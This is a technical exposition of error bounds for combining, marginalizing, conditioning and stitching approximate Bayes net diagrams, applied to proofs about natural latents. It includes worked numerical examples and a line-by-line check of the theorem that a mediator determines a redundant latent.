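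We therefore have to add an arrow. If we reverse U → X first and then U → Y, the result is A → X → Y ← B with an extra arrow A → Y. This diagram still implies that B is independent of A and X, but not that A is independent of Y. Richardson and Spirtes point out that an analysis based on it would hide that the first treatment doesn't affect the second outcome. Reversing the arrows in the other order gives the mirror image, which still implies that A is independent of Y, but not that X is independent of B.

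A proof that needs both independences can carry both diagrams forward, each with an error of at most ε. It can also use the graphs of Richardson and Spirtes, which allow two-headed arrows, so that the single graph A → X ↔ Y ← B represents both independences.

Even then, the diagram loses some information about U's role. Evans shows that no class of ordinary graphs, however many kinds of edge it has, can represent all the constraints that hidden variables impose on the other variables. Some of these constraints are inequalities of the kind John Bell identified in 1964, and the two-treatment diagram has one. Suppose A, B, X and Y are bits, A and B are fair coins, and the goal is for X and Y to differ when A = B = 1 and agree otherwise. Once U and any private noise are fixed, X depends only on A, and Y only on B. If X and Y agree in the three cases where they should, then X has the same value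 for both values of A, and Y for both values of B, so they also agree when A = B = 1. At least one of the four cases therefore fails, and the success rate is at most 75%. Yet a distribution that always succeeds, with X a fair coin independent of A and B, satisfies both independences exactly. A proof about natural latents will rarely need an inequality like this, but one that does has to derive it while U is still in the diagram.

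### Conditioning on a value

Summing over a variable is different from learning its value, and only the summing is free. Conditional divergence is an average over the values of the known variable, weighted by their probabilities, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define it. The chain rule, applied to a variable Z, therefore gives

Σ P(z) · KL( P(·|z) ‖ P_G(·|z) ) ≤ ε.

The terms in the sum are nonnegative, so each is at most ε. The divergence at a value z with probability p is therefore at most ε/p. For example, if the error on the whole diagram is 0.001 bits and p = 0.01, the divergence at z can be as large as 0.1 bits.

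The bound is tight. Let Z = 1 with probability 0.01. When Z = 1, X is a fair coin flip and Y = X; otherwise, X and Y are independent fair coin flips. The diagram X ← Z → Y has an error of 0.01 bits, but its error conditional on Z = 1 is 1 bit.

So there is no uniform bound over all values, and for a continuous variable, where each single value has probability zero, the average error implies nothing about any particular value. It does imply that large errors are rare. If the average error is 0.0001 bits, the values where the error exceeds 0.01 bits have a total probability of at most 1%. This is often enough for a theorem about typical cases.

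Fixing a variable's value also changes the arrows. Shachter's *Evidence Absorption and Propagation Through Evidence Reversals* (2013) gives the procedure. Arrows out of the observed variable disappear, because its value is now a constant. Arrows into it must be reversed, which can add arrows among its ancestors. If every variable has at most one parent, as in chains and the mediation diagram, no new arrows are needed. In either case P_G(·|z) fits the resulting diagram, so factorization transfer gives the bound ε/p for P(·|z).

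New arrows do become necessary when someone selects data by an outcome. Suppose an investigator discards every case in which the two witnesses disagree. Agreement depends on both reports, so it is a common child of X1 and X2, and it has probability 0.82. Before the selection, the reports are independent given the coin. Afterwards they are always equal, but the coin doesn't quite determine them, because both witnesses are sometimes wrong. The mediation error rises from zero to 0.095 bits. Dividing the original error of zero by 0.82 gives a bound of zero, but that bound applies only to the diagram with an added arrow between X1 and X2.

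### Why the step cannot be undone

A good fit on some of the variables does not imply a good fit on all of them, as the XOR example again shows. Each pair of its three bits fits the diagram with no arrows exactly, but the three together have an error of 1 bit, or k bits in the version with strings. Since k can be arbitrarily large, no function of the errors on the pairs can bound the error on all three.

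Testing a candidate latent on data is easier if you check only that each pair of observed variables is independent given Λ, rather than checking all of them jointly, but pairwise independence doesn't establish mediation for three or more variables. If the three observed variables are the XOR bits and Λ is a constant, every pair passes the test, but the mediation error is 1 bit.

According to a comment on *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, the safe way to bring a variable back is to give it an incoming arrow from every other variable. Its term in the sum identity is then zero, so the error stays the same, but the diagram contains no information about how the variable relates to the others. To recover that information, a proof must return to the original diagram or add a premise about how the separate groups of variables interact, as the stitching rule does.

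## Combining diagrams over the same variables: the Frankenstein rule

Most proofs about natural latents start from several diagrams and merge them into one that implies more than any of them alone. A comment under *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gives the example of two groups of scientists who experiment on the same system and each find a diagram that fits it. If both diagrams are consistent with one ordering of the variables, the groups can combine them variable by variable, keeping as few arrows as possible. The combined diagram's error is at most the sum of the two original errors.

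### The rule

Suppose P satisfies the diagrams G1, …, Gm, which all cover the same variables, and suppose the variables can be ordered so that every arrow in every diagram points from an earlier variable to a later one. We can build a new diagram by choosing one of G1, …, Gm for each variable and copying all the arrows into that variable from the chosen diagram. P also satisfies this new diagram. Wentworth and Lorell call it a Frankenstein diagram and the rule the Frankenstein Rule.

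A common order exists exactly when the graph containing the arrows of all the diagrams has no directed cycle.

With m diagrams and n variables, there are up to m^n ways to choose the variables' parents, and P satisfies every resulting diagram. *Ordering-Based Search* (2012) presents an algorithm for learning Bayes nets from data that relies on the same freedom. Once the order is fixed, the choice of parents for one variable does not restrict the choice for another.

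*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* illustrates the rule with two starting diagrams over five variables. The diagrams can't contradict each other, because arrows allow dependences but don't require them. A reader objected that no distribution could satisfy both, since only one of them implies that X1 and X4 are independent given X5.

The exact rule follows from a much older theorem in *Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 2013), a paper from the 1980s. Verma and Pearl start with an order of the variables and, for each variable, pick any set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the remaining earlier ones. They prove that the diagram with these sets as parents implies only true independences. The parent sets don't have to come from the same source, so they can come from different diagrams.

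Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, use the term "causal input list" for such a list, which has one independence statement per variable. They prove that d-separation finds every independence statement that follows from it. Their result depends on all the statements using the same variable order, and they warn that whether a statement follows from an arbitrary set of independence statements may be undecidable. According to *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Studený later proved that no finite set of deductive rules is enough for the general case.

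### The error bound

Call the common order X1, …, Xn. By the sum identity, the error of each diagram Gj is a sum of one term per variable:

e(i,j) = I(Xi ; earlier non-parents of Xi in Gj | parents of Xi in Gj).

Let σ(i) be the number of the diagram that supplies the parents of Xi. All arrows in the new diagram point forward in the same order, so it has no cycle, and the identity applies to it too:

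error of the new diagram = Σ e(i,σ(i)), summed over the variables.

Each of these terms is part of the error of one of the original diagrams, and none appears twice. The remaining terms in those errors are never negative. So if G1, …, Gm have errors of at most ε1, …, εm, the new diagram has an error of at most ε1 + … + εm.

Wentworth and Lorell give this bound, and *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* adds a sharper one for proofs that bound each term separately. It sums only the bounds for the terms that the new diagram uses. The difference is small for two diagrams but can be large for many. Suppose ten diagrams cover the same eleven variables, and in each diagram every variable after the first has a term of 0.001 bits. Each diagram then has an error of 0.01 bits, so the simple bound for a combination of all ten is 0.1 bits. But any combination uses ten of the terms, so its error is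 0.01 bits.

Even without separate bounds for each variable, a diagram doesn't count towards the total if it supplies no parents, or supplies them only to the first variable in the order, whose term is always zero. The separate bounds must all refer to the common order.

### An example that reaches the bound

Let X1 be a fair bit, and let X2 be equal to X1 with probability 0.55. X3 is a copy of X2 that sometimes flips, with probability 0.05 if X1 = 0 and 0.15 if X1 = 1. Two diagrams fit this distribution well:

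- X1 → X3 ← X2 leaves out the arrow from X1 to X2. Its error is I(X1;X2) = 1 − 0.9928 = 0.0072 bits, where 0.9928 is the entropy of a bit with probabilities 45% and 55%.
- X1 → X2 → X3 leaves out the arrow from X1 to X3. Its error is I(X1;X3|X2) = H(X3|X2) − H(X3|X1,X2) = 0.4688 − 0.4481 = 0.0207 bits.

Both diagrams respect the order X1, X2, X3. Taking the parents of X2 from the first diagram and those of X3 from the second gives a diagram in which X1 is unconnected and the only arrow is X2 → X3. The table breaks down each diagram's error in bits.

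| Variable | X1 → X3 ← X2 | X1 → X2 → X3 | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 | 0.0072 | 0 | 0.0072 |
| X3 | 0 | 0.0207 | 0.0207 |
| Total | 0.0072 | 0.0207 | 0.0279 |

The combination uses every term that isn't zero, so its error equals the sum of the two original errors. No general bound with a constant below 1 is therefore possible. A direct calculation gives the same result. The new diagram requires X1 to be independent of X2 and X3 together, and the chain rule for mutual information gives

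I(X1;X2,X3) = I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X3|X2).

This step is known in the literature on conditional independence as contraction, and it is an equality for every distribution.

The opposite choice takes the parents of X2 from the second diagram and those of X3 from the first. It gives a complete diagram with zero error, which is useless in a proof. For any two diagrams, a combination and its opposite together use every term once, so their errors add up to ε1 + ε2.

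### Why the diagrams need a common order

Let A be a fair bit and B a copy of it. The diagrams A → B and B → A are both complete, so both have zero error. If we take A's empty parent set from A → B and B's from B → A, we get a diagram with no arrows and an error of I(A;B) = 1 bit. If A is instead a string of k random bits, the error is k bits, so the rule has no error bound without a common order.

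Drawing both original diagrams in one graph reveals the mistake, because the arrows A → B and B → A form a cycle. The finished diagram has no cycle, so checking it alone would miss the mistake.

The proof fails because of B's term. In the order A, B, the new diagram's error is I(B;A). The error of B → A does not include this quantity, because B comes first in that diagram and its term is zero.

Often two diagrams have no common order as drawn but have one after a rewrite that adds no error. For example, the arrow between Λ and X1 points in opposite directions in mediation, X1 ← Λ → X2, and the weak redundancy chain, X2 → X1 → Λ. Rerooting the chain gives Λ → X1 → X2 with the same error, and both diagrams are then consistent with the order Λ, X1, X2.

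When covered reversals aren't enough, the rewrite has to add arrows. *Deriving a Minimal I-map of a Belief Network* (2013) describes a diagram built for a given target order, in which each variable's parents are a minimal set of earlier variables that, according to the old diagram, makes it independent of the other earlier ones. This adds no error but may lose independences. For the two copies of a bit, rewriting B → A for the order A, B gives A → B. B then has A as its parent in both diagrams, so we can no longer choose the version of B without parents.

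The work grew out of an attempt to combine the networks of several experts, and the choice of order appeared to be the key to a result with few arrows. The choice matters in proofs too. Take these two diagrams over X1, X2 and X3:

- X1 → X3, with X2 unconnected. Its error is I(X2;X1,X3).
- X2 → X3, with X1 unconnected. Its error is I(X1;X2,X3).

Both diagrams respect the order X1, X2, X3. In that order, only X3 has different parents in the two diagrams, so every combination is one of the original diagrams. But we can reverse both arrows without adding error, which gives X3 → X1 and X3 → X2, and both diagrams then respect the order X3, X1, X2. Now we can use the second diagram for X1 and the first for X2, so neither has parents. The result has no arrows, so all three variables are independent, with an error of at most the sum of the original two. Someone whose proof seems to need a stronger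 conclusion than the rule gives should try other orders before looking for another rule.

The proof works under a weaker condition than a common order for whole diagrams. Given its parents, a variable is independent of all its non-descendants (the variables that can't be reached from it by following arrows forward), with an error no larger than the diagram's. So the new diagram only needs an order in which everything that comes before a variable is a non-descendant of it in the diagram that supplied its parents. The bound is then one ε for each variable after the first, instead of one for each diagram. The two copies of a bit fail this weaker condition too. Placing A before B fails because A is a descendant of B in B → A, and placing B before A fails in the same way.

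### Selecting parents, not intersecting them

For each variable, the rule lets us copy the complete parent set from one of the diagrams. It does not let us keep only the parents that two diagrams share.

For a natural latent in the order Λ, X1, X2, mediation gives X2 the single parent Λ, while the rerooted redundancy chain gives it the single parent X1. Either parent can make the other unnecessary, but that doesn't justify removing both. For the coin and two witnesses who each err one time in a thousand, the mediation error is zero and the redundancy error is 0.0094 bits. Leaving X2 without parents gives an error of 0.989 bits, nearly the full bit of information in the coin toss.

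Verma and Pearl list the property behind this inference, called intersection, separately from the four properties their theorem uses, and state it only for distributions in which every probability is positive. *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* shows that each of the four corresponds to an inequality or equality between conditional mutual informations, with no constants that could grow. *Belief Networks*, a textbook chapter, gives matching advice for building a diagram from scratch, which is to choose any one minimal parent set if several would do.

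Taking all the parents from every diagram, by contrast, is always safe because it only adds arrows, so the error is at most that of the best original diagram. Researchers often merge networks from several sources this way. *Bayesian Network Structural Consensus via Greedy Min-Cut Analysis* (2025) describes a method that first rewrites each network for a shared order and then takes the union of the arrows. The result keeps only the independences that all the networks share. *Genetic Algorithms for Tractable Bayesian Network Fusion via Pre-Fusion Edge Pruning* (2026) criticizes this because a dependence found in just one network has to appear in the result, and proposes keeping a representative subset of the dependences instead.

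Such caution is less necessary in a proof, because all the diagrams describe the same distribution P. If one diagram lacks an arrow, the combined diagram can omit it even if every other diagram includes it, as long as the variable the arrow points to takes all its parents from the diagram that lacks it.

### Joint independence

Someone rolls three dice. The first is independent of the other two taken together, and the same is true of the second and the third. It follows that all three are jointly independent, so the probability of any result is the product of three separate probabilities. In *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, this is the Joint Independence Rule. Its approximate version, for n variables, is:

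if I(Xi ; all the others) ≤ εi for every i, then the diagram with no arrows has an error of at most ε1 + … + εn.

The post leaves it as an exercise to derive this from the Frankenstein Rule. A reader who solved it in the comments noticed that the rule doesn't apply immediately, because each premise is a diagram with only two nodes, one for Xi and one for all the other variables together. The derivation therefore has three steps:

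1. Fix an order X1, …, Xn. In the diagram for Xi, split the large node into separate variables, with an arrow from each earlier one to each later one. This group is complete and has no parents outside it, so the error is still I(Xi ; all the others).
2. Check the order. Every arrow in every diagram now points forward, so the order is common to all of them.
3. Take the parents of each Xi from its own diagram, where it has none.

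With the sharper bound, the combination uses only the term I(Xi ; X1, …, Xi−1) from the diagram for Xi, and this term is zero for the first variable. We can order the variables in any way, so we can put the one with the largest ε first. The error is then at most the sum of the other ε's, and one of the n premises is unnecessary.

This improved bound can't be lowered in general. For example, if three alarms always go off together, on one day in a thousand, each has 0.0114 bits of mutual information with the other two. The original bound is then 0.0342 bits and the improved one is 0.0228 bits. The true error is the sum of the three separate entropies minus the joint entropy, or 3 × 0.0114 − 0.0114 = 0.0228 bits, which equals the improved bound.

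*Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* has a more general theorem about premises like these, which state unconditional independences. It bounds the error of any independence that follows from them by their total error times the number of variables on the smaller side of the conclusion. That factor is 2 when the conclusion is that the pair (X1, X2) is independent of the pair (X3, X4). Going through the diagram with no arrows gives a factor of 1, because the diagram's error is at least as large as that of any independence it implies.

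### From joint independence to mediation

The rule also works conditionally, which is the version that matters most for natural latents. The derivation is the same, except that Λ comes first in the order and has an arrow to every other variable. If each observed variable satisfies I(Xi ; all the others | Λ) ≤ εi, then Λ mediates between all of them, again with an error of at most the sum of all the ε's except the largest. For twenty observed variables with an ε of 0.001 bits each, the mediation error is at most 0.019 bits.

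The mediation error can grow with the number of variables, as this bound allows. If twenty alarms always go off together whatever the value of Λ, and rarely enough that each εi is 0.001 bits, the mediation error is exactly 0.019 bits. Conversely, a mediation error of ε guarantees that each observed variable is independent of all the others given Λ to within ε.

### Why pairwise independence is not enough

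The premises must compare each variable with all the others at once. In the XOR example, three bits are independent in every pair but have a joint error of 1 bit. Testing larger groups doesn't solve the problem. For example, suppose n − 1 bits are fair coin tosses and one more bit records whether the number of heads is odd. Any n − 1 of these n bits are exactly independent, but all n together have an error of 1 bit because the last bit is a function of the rest.

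The Frankenstein rule requires all the diagrams to cover the same variables, so a proof can't use it to combine pairwise independences. For the XOR bits A, B and C, the error of the final diagram includes the term I(C;A,B), which is 1 bit. The diagrams over pairs bound only I(C;A) and I(C;B), which are both zero. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* doesn't state this requirement explicitly. A commenter noticed it after trying to combine two diagrams, each missing a different variable.

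If we add the missing variable back to each diagram, with an arrow from every other variable, the order condition blocks the false conclusion. The diagram for A and B becomes A → C ← B, and the one for B and C becomes B → A ← C. They have no common order because the first has an arrow from A to C and the second has one from C to A. Rewriting either diagram to fit the other's order requires adding an arrow between its two independent variables.

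## Stitching diagrams that share some variables

A proof often has diagrams that share only some of their variables. For example, one covers A and B, another covers B and C, and the proof needs a single diagram over all three. Each letter can stand for a group of variables. The Frankenstein rule doesn't apply, because its diagrams must cover the same variables. Wentworth and Lorell's stitching rule can combine the two diagrams, but it needs a third premise, that B is a Markov blanket between A and C, meaning that I(A;C|B) is zero or small.

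*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* motivates the rule with the example of a control system and its environment. Each has its own complicated diagram, but the two interact only through sensors and actuators, which appear in both diagrams.

### When the shared variables come before C

The simplest case is the one where the BC diagram has no arrow from C into B. To join the diagrams, let every variable in A and B keep its parents from the AB diagram, and every variable in C keep its parents from the BC diagram. Then

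error of the joined diagram ≤ error of AB + error of BC + I(A;C|B).

To prove this, we list A and B in an order that respects the AB diagram, then C in an order that respects the BC diagram, and apply the sum identity. The variables in A and B have the same parents and predecessors as in the AB diagram, so their terms sum to exactly that diagram's error.

A variable Ci in C has more predecessors than it had in the BC diagram, because A now comes before it. The chain rule splits its term in two:

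I(Ci ; A and the other earlier non-parents | parents) = I(Ci ; earlier non-parents in B and C | parents) + I(Ci ; A | B, earlier C).

The first part is Ci's term in the BC diagram. The second parts sum to I(A;C|B) over all the variables in C. So the joined error equals the AB error, plus the C terms of the BC error, plus the separation error. The bound follows because the B terms of the BC error, which the joined diagram doesn't use, can't be negative.

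The two diagrams may put the variables of B in different orders, and arrows between A and B may run in either direction. The example theorem in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* needs only this case. In that theorem, A is one agent's latent, B is the set of observed variables, and C is another agent's latent, drawn as a child of the observed variables.

### A relay with three small errors

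Five radio stations pass a yes-or-no message down a line, with both answers equally likely. X1 to X5 are the versions the stations hold, in order. Each of the four links between stations reverses the message 2% of the time on clear nights and 20% of the time on stormy ones. One night in ten is stormy, and given the weather, each link reverses the message independently of the others.

One group of engineers studies stations 1 to 3 and models them as the chain X1 → X2 → X3. Another studies stations 3 to 5 and uses X3 → X4 → X5. Neither chain fits exactly, because a reversal on one link is evidence of a storm, and a storm makes a reversal on the next link more likely.

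Let Fi be 1 if link i reverses the message and 0 otherwise. The reversals don't depend on the message, so each error is a mutual information between reversals.

| Diagram or premise | Error | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2 → X3 | I(X1;X3\|X2) = I(F1;F2) | 0.0031 |
| X3 → X4 → X5 | I(X3;X5\|X4) = I(F3;F4) | 0.0031 |
| X3 separates the two halves | I(X1,X2;X4,X5\|X3) = I(F1,F2;F3,F4) | 0.0107 |
| X1 → X2 → X3 → X4 → X5 | sum of the three | 0.0169 |

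A direct calculation gives the same result. The entropies of the four links' reversals sum to 0.9322 bits, their joint entropy is 0.9153 bits, and the difference is the error of the long chain. The bound is an equality here, so no constant below 1 would work. Equality holds because B is a single variable without parents in the BC diagram, so the joined diagram uses every nonzero term.

The separation premise has the largest of the three errors. It is also the easiest premise to forget, because no one draws it when joining two chains end to end. Adding only the errors of the two short chains gives 0.0062 bits, a little over a third of the correct total.

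The error can be much larger than that. Suppose the weather has no effect, but a saboteur tosses a fair coin every night and, if it lands heads, reverses the message on links 1 and 3. The other two links are perfect. X3 always equals X2, and X5 always equals X4, so both short chains fit exactly. The two reversals cancel, so station 5 always receives the original message. In the long chain, though, the first and third links are each pure noise, so X5 is independent of X1. The long chain's error is 1 bit, all of it from the separation premise.

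This is the XOR example with five stations, and the error again grows without limit as the messages get longer. Neither group of engineers can detect the saboteur from its own data. The failed derivation that revealed the reordering rule to be invalid also left out a separation premise.

### Where the separation premise can come from

Data on A, B and C together can test the premise. Without such data, a proof needs some other reason to believe it.

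In their March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell assume that two agents' latents are independent given the observed variables. They point out that an agent can ensure this by replacing her latent with a fresh sample from its distribution given the observed variables, drawn with new random bits. The result then applies to the fresh sample, which may differ from the original latent.

Another option is available if B nearly determines C, because

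I(A;C|B) ≤ H(C|B).

If little uncertainty about C remains once B is known, learning A can't reduce it by much. This bound works well for a latent with strong redundancy, but it doesn't help with the radio stations, where H(X4,X5|X3) is 0.463 bits, more than forty times the actual separation error.

The September 2025 version of the paper no longer lists the stitching rule and instead relies on this shortcut, which Wentworth and Lorell call the Dangly Bit Lemma. Suppose X determines Y to within ε, meaning H(Y|X) ≤ ε, and some diagram that contains X holds to within ε′. If we add a copy of Y to that diagram as a child of X, the new diagram holds to within ε + ε′.

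The lemma is the simple case of stitching, with X as the whole of B and Y as C. The diagram X → Y is complete and has no error, and the separation error is at most ε. The bound holds even if the diagram already contains another copy of Y. For the coin and two witnesses who are each wrong one time in a thousand, H(Λ|X1) is 0.0114 bits, so adding a copy of the coin's result as a child of X1 in any diagram increases the error by at most that much.

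### Why simply uniting the arrows fails

Drawing all the arrows of two exact diagrams in one picture can produce a diagram with error. Let A, B and C be three copies of one fair bit. The diagrams A → B and C → B are both complete, so they have no error, and B separates A from C exactly. Combining the arrows gives A → B ← C. This diagram requires A and C to be independent, but they are equal, so its error is 1 bit.

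Reversing C → B first repairs the step. That arrow is covered, so the reversal adds no error, and all of B now comes before C. Joining A → B and B → C gives A → B → C, which fits exactly.

The united diagram also does not generally satisfy the separation premise, because B is a collider in it and conditioning on B usually makes A and C dependent.

### Arrows entering the blanket from both sides

If B contains several variables, some may have parents in A and others parents in C. Reversing arrows until all of B comes before C is always possible, but it can add arrows and lose independences that the proof needs. The published rule avoids this. In the March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell give it five conditions, here in terms of A, B and C:

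1. The distribution of A and B fits the AB diagram.
2. The distribution of B and C fits the BC diagram.
3. B separates A from C.
4. Each variable in B is a child of A variables in the AB diagram or of C variables in the BC diagram, but not both.
5. Some ordering of all the variables respects both diagrams.

In the stitched diagram, A variables take their parents from the AB diagram and C variables take theirs from the BC diagram. A shared variable takes all its parents from the AB diagram if it has a parent in A, and from the BC diagram if it has a parent in C. Condition 4 as written doesn't cover shared variables with no parent in A or C, but *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* lets them take their parents from either diagram, and the proof works for them too. The stated bound is again the sum of the two diagram errors and the separation error.

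A thermostat has a blanket of this kind. Let T0 be the room's temperature at noon, S the thermometer reading, K the controller's internal state, M the heater setting, and T1 the temperature an hour later. The room model covers everything except K and has the arrows T0 → S, S → M, T0 → T1 and M → T1. The controller model is S → K → M. The shared variables are S and M. S has a parent in the room, and M has a parent in the controller. Both models respect the order T0, S, K, M, T1, and the stitched diagram is

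T0 → S → K → M → T1, with an extra arrow T0 → T1.

The bound holds for any blanket that meets the conditions. For each shared variable, the stitched diagram uses the parents from one original diagram and leaves those from the other unused. The unused parent sets define a leftover diagram over B alone, because condition 4 guarantees that all these parents are in B. Condition 5 guarantees that the leftover diagram has no cycle. In the thermostat example, the leftover diagram is S → M.

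Now multiply the products for the AB and BC diagrams. Each variable in A or C contributes one factor, and each shared variable contributes two, one for the stitched diagram and one for the leftover diagram. Hence

P_AB · P_BC = P_stitched · P_leftover.

The separation error I(A;C|B) is the average of log [P(a,b,c) · P(b) / (P(a,b) · P(b,c))]. Adding the errors of the two original diagrams, which are the averages of log [P(a,b)/P_AB] and log [P(b,c)/P_BC], cancels P(a,b) and P(b,c). What remains is the average of

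log [ P(a,b,c) · P(b) / (P_AB · P_BC) ].

Replace the denominator with P_stitched · P_leftover, and the logarithm splits into the errors of those two diagrams:

error of stitched + error of leftover = error of AB + error of BC + I(A;C|B).

The leftover error is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative, and dropping it gives the published bound. Wentworth and Lorell's proof uses essentially the same argument. The leftover error is also the amount by which the bound is loose. The thermostat's leftover diagram is complete, so it has no error and the bound is exact. If B instead contains two variables that share 0.01 bits, and both original diagrams treat them as independent, the bound can include those 0.01 bits twice.

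### What goes wrong without a common order

The leftover error is guaranteed not to be negative only if P_leftover is a probability distribution, and that depends on the common order. Let A, B1, B2 and C be copies of one fair bit, with the diagrams

A → B1 → B2 and C → B2 → B1.

Both diagrams fit exactly, B1 and B2 together separate A from C, and condition 4 holds because only B1 has a parent in A and only B2 has one in C. But B1 comes before B2 in one diagram and after it in the other. Stitching gives two disconnected pairs, A → B1 and C → B2, which require A and C to be independent. The error is therefore 1 bit, although every premise has zero error.

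The leftover product is P(b1|b2) · P(b2|b1), which equals 1 when both bits are 0 and when both are 1. It therefore sums to 2 instead of 1, and the leftover "error" is −1 bit. As with the Frankenstein rule, the finished diagram has no cycle, so checking for cycles doesn't reveal the problem. Rerooting the BC chain as B1 → B2 → C makes the joined diagram A → B1 → B2 → C, which has no error.

The control system that motivates the rule can break the same condition. Without time steps, the environment's diagram would be M → T → S, where T is a single temperature, and the controller's would be S → K → M. Together they form a loop. Splitting the temperature into T0 and T1 makes a common order possible.

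### A sharper bound that does not hold

Both *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* and the March 2025 draft add that separate bounds for each variable tighten the stitching bound in the same way as the Frankenstein bound. Read literally, this means the tighter bound counts only the terms for the parent sets that the stitched diagram uses, plus the separation error. This is correct when all of B comes before C and the terms of the BC diagram refer to an order that also puts B first, but it fails in general.

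Suppose the thermostat's thermometer is broken and always gives the same reading, so the controller's state never changes. The room is cold at noon on half the days, and someone turns the heater on by hand on exactly those days. S and K are constant, so the controller model S → K → M fits perfectly and the separation error is zero. The room model has an error of 1 bit, because M depends on T0 and the model has no arrow between them.

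That whole bit is in M's term, and in the stitched diagram M takes its parents from the controller model, so counting only the used terms gives a bound of zero. But the stitched diagram has no arrow from T0 to M either, and its true error is 1 bit, which is within the bound given by the simple sum of the three errors.

The corrected version includes one more term for each shared variable Bi. In an order that respects both diagrams, the stitched error is exactly the sum of the used terms, the separation error, and

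I(Bi ; earlier variables on the opposite side | earlier variables in B)

for every shared variable. The opposite side is C if Bi takes its parents from the AB diagram, and A if it takes them from the BC diagram. For the broken thermostat, M's extra term is I(M;T0|S) = 1 bit. A proof that can't bound these terms separately should use the full errors of both diagrams.

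## Checking a whole proof: any mediator captures any redundant latent

The central theorem of Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper has a proof of only a few lines. It concerns two latents over the same observed variables. One of them, Λ, mediates between the observed variables. The other, Λ′, is redundant, so each observed variable determines it, at least approximately. The theorem, which Wentworth and Lorell call "Mediator Determines Redund", is that Λ then determines Λ′. For two observed variables, suppose that

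I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ δ, H(Λ′|X1) ≤ ε1 and H(Λ′|X2) ≤ ε2.

Then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ δ + ε1 + ε2.

The paper uses one symbol for both redundancy errors, so its bound has the form ε_med + 2ε_red. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains the idea by comparing Λ to a pipe between X1 and X2. If information can pass between them only through the pipe, any information present at both ends must have gone through it.

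### What the theorem gives two agents

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X1 and X2, and each has a latent that mediates between the two variables. If Alice's latent is also redundant, the theorem applies with Bob's latent as Λ and hers as Λ′. Once his latent is known, the remaining uncertainty about hers is at most his mediation error plus her two redundancy errors. Her own mediation error doesn't enter the bound, and she only needs to know that his latent mediates.

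Redundancy is also necessary for such a guarantee. X1 is itself a mediator, because once X1 is known, there is no uncertainty about it left for X2 to reduce. The same is true of X2, so Bob could use either as his latent. If Alice's guarantee holds to within ε for every latent Bob might choose, it holds for these two, so H(Λ′|X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ′|X2) ≤ ε. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post about the paper noted that Alice's mediation still has to be assumed separately. A constant is a function of every latent Bob could have, so it meets the guarantee without containing any information.

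When Λ is a natural latent, the theorem implies that every other mediator determines Λ and that Λ determines every other redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same variables therefore determine each other, up to the errors in the bound.

Another commenter applied the theorem to a human and an AI that make the same predictions about some future observations. If the AI's latent mediates and the human's is redundant, the human can estimate her latent from the AI's without seeing the observations. The commenter added that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining, and the theorem doesn't help with those.

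### Drawing a variable twice

As a diagram, the theorem's conclusion is Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, with two copies of Λ′ as in the strong redundancy diagrams.

The sum identity also holds for diagrams with copies. The first copy in the order contributes its usual term. The variables before the second copy already include its value, so its term is the whole of H(Λ′ | its parents). In Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, the second copy's term is H(Λ′|Λ), and the other terms are zero.

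Removing a copy never adds error, because it is a case of marginalization. Adding one can introduce error even if the diagram already contains the variable. A diagram whose only node is a fair coin has no error, but adding a second, unconnected copy of the coin gives an error of 1 bit.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that "determined" here means only that the conditional entropy is near zero, and leaves open whether some function then gives the right value with high probability. Such a function exists, because the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits. The converse can fail if the rare exceptions have many possible values. For example, a variable that is zero 99.9% of the time and otherwise a random string of 1,000 bits is easy to guess, but its entropy is 1.01 bits.

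The Dangly Bit Lemma, a special case of stitching, lets us attach a copy of Y to a diagram as a child of X while adding at most H(Y|X) to the diagram's error. The exact increase is I(Y;Z|X), where Z is the diagram's other variables. This equals H(Y|X) if Z already contains a copy of Y.

### The diagram proof, line by line

We can use the coin and its witnesses to put numbers on each line. The coin's result is now Λ′, and the two witnesses, X1 and X2, each err one time in a thousand, so H(Λ′|X1) = H(Λ′|X2) = 0.0114 bits. Let Λ be the report of a third witness, who errs independently of them 0.133% of the time. Given this report, the other two share only 0.0100 bits, so it nearly mediates between them.

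| Line | Diagram | Rule | Bound | Actual error in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X1 ← Λ → X2 | Premise | δ | 0.0100 |
| 2 | Λ′ ← X1 ← Λ → X2 | Attach Λ′ to X1 | δ + ε1 | 0.0214 |
| 3 | Λ′ ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ′ | Attach Λ′ to X2 | δ + ε1 + ε2 | 0.0328 |
| 4 | Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′ | Marginalize out X1 and X2 | δ + ε1 + ε2 | 0.0146 |

Line 2 uses the lemma with X1 as the parent. Line 3 uses it again with X2 as the parent. Because the diagram already contains Λ′, this step adds the full 0.0114 bits.

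In line 4, X1 lies between Λ and one copy, and X2 lies between Λ and the other. X1 and X2 each have one parent and one child, so we can remove each by drawing an arrow from Λ to the corresponding copy. This step would be valid if the copies were two different variables, so the marginalization rule applies and adds no error. The error of the last diagram is H(Λ′|Λ), the quantity in the theorem.

With δ = 0.01 and both redundancy errors equal to 0.0114, the bound is 0.0328 bits. Someone who hears only the third witness can therefore guess the coin's result with an error probability of at most 1.64%. Their best guess is to believe the witness, which gives an actual error of 0.133%. The entropy alone can't guarantee an error below 1.64%, because it would also be 0.0328 bits if the guesser were certain in 96.72% of cases and had even odds in the rest.

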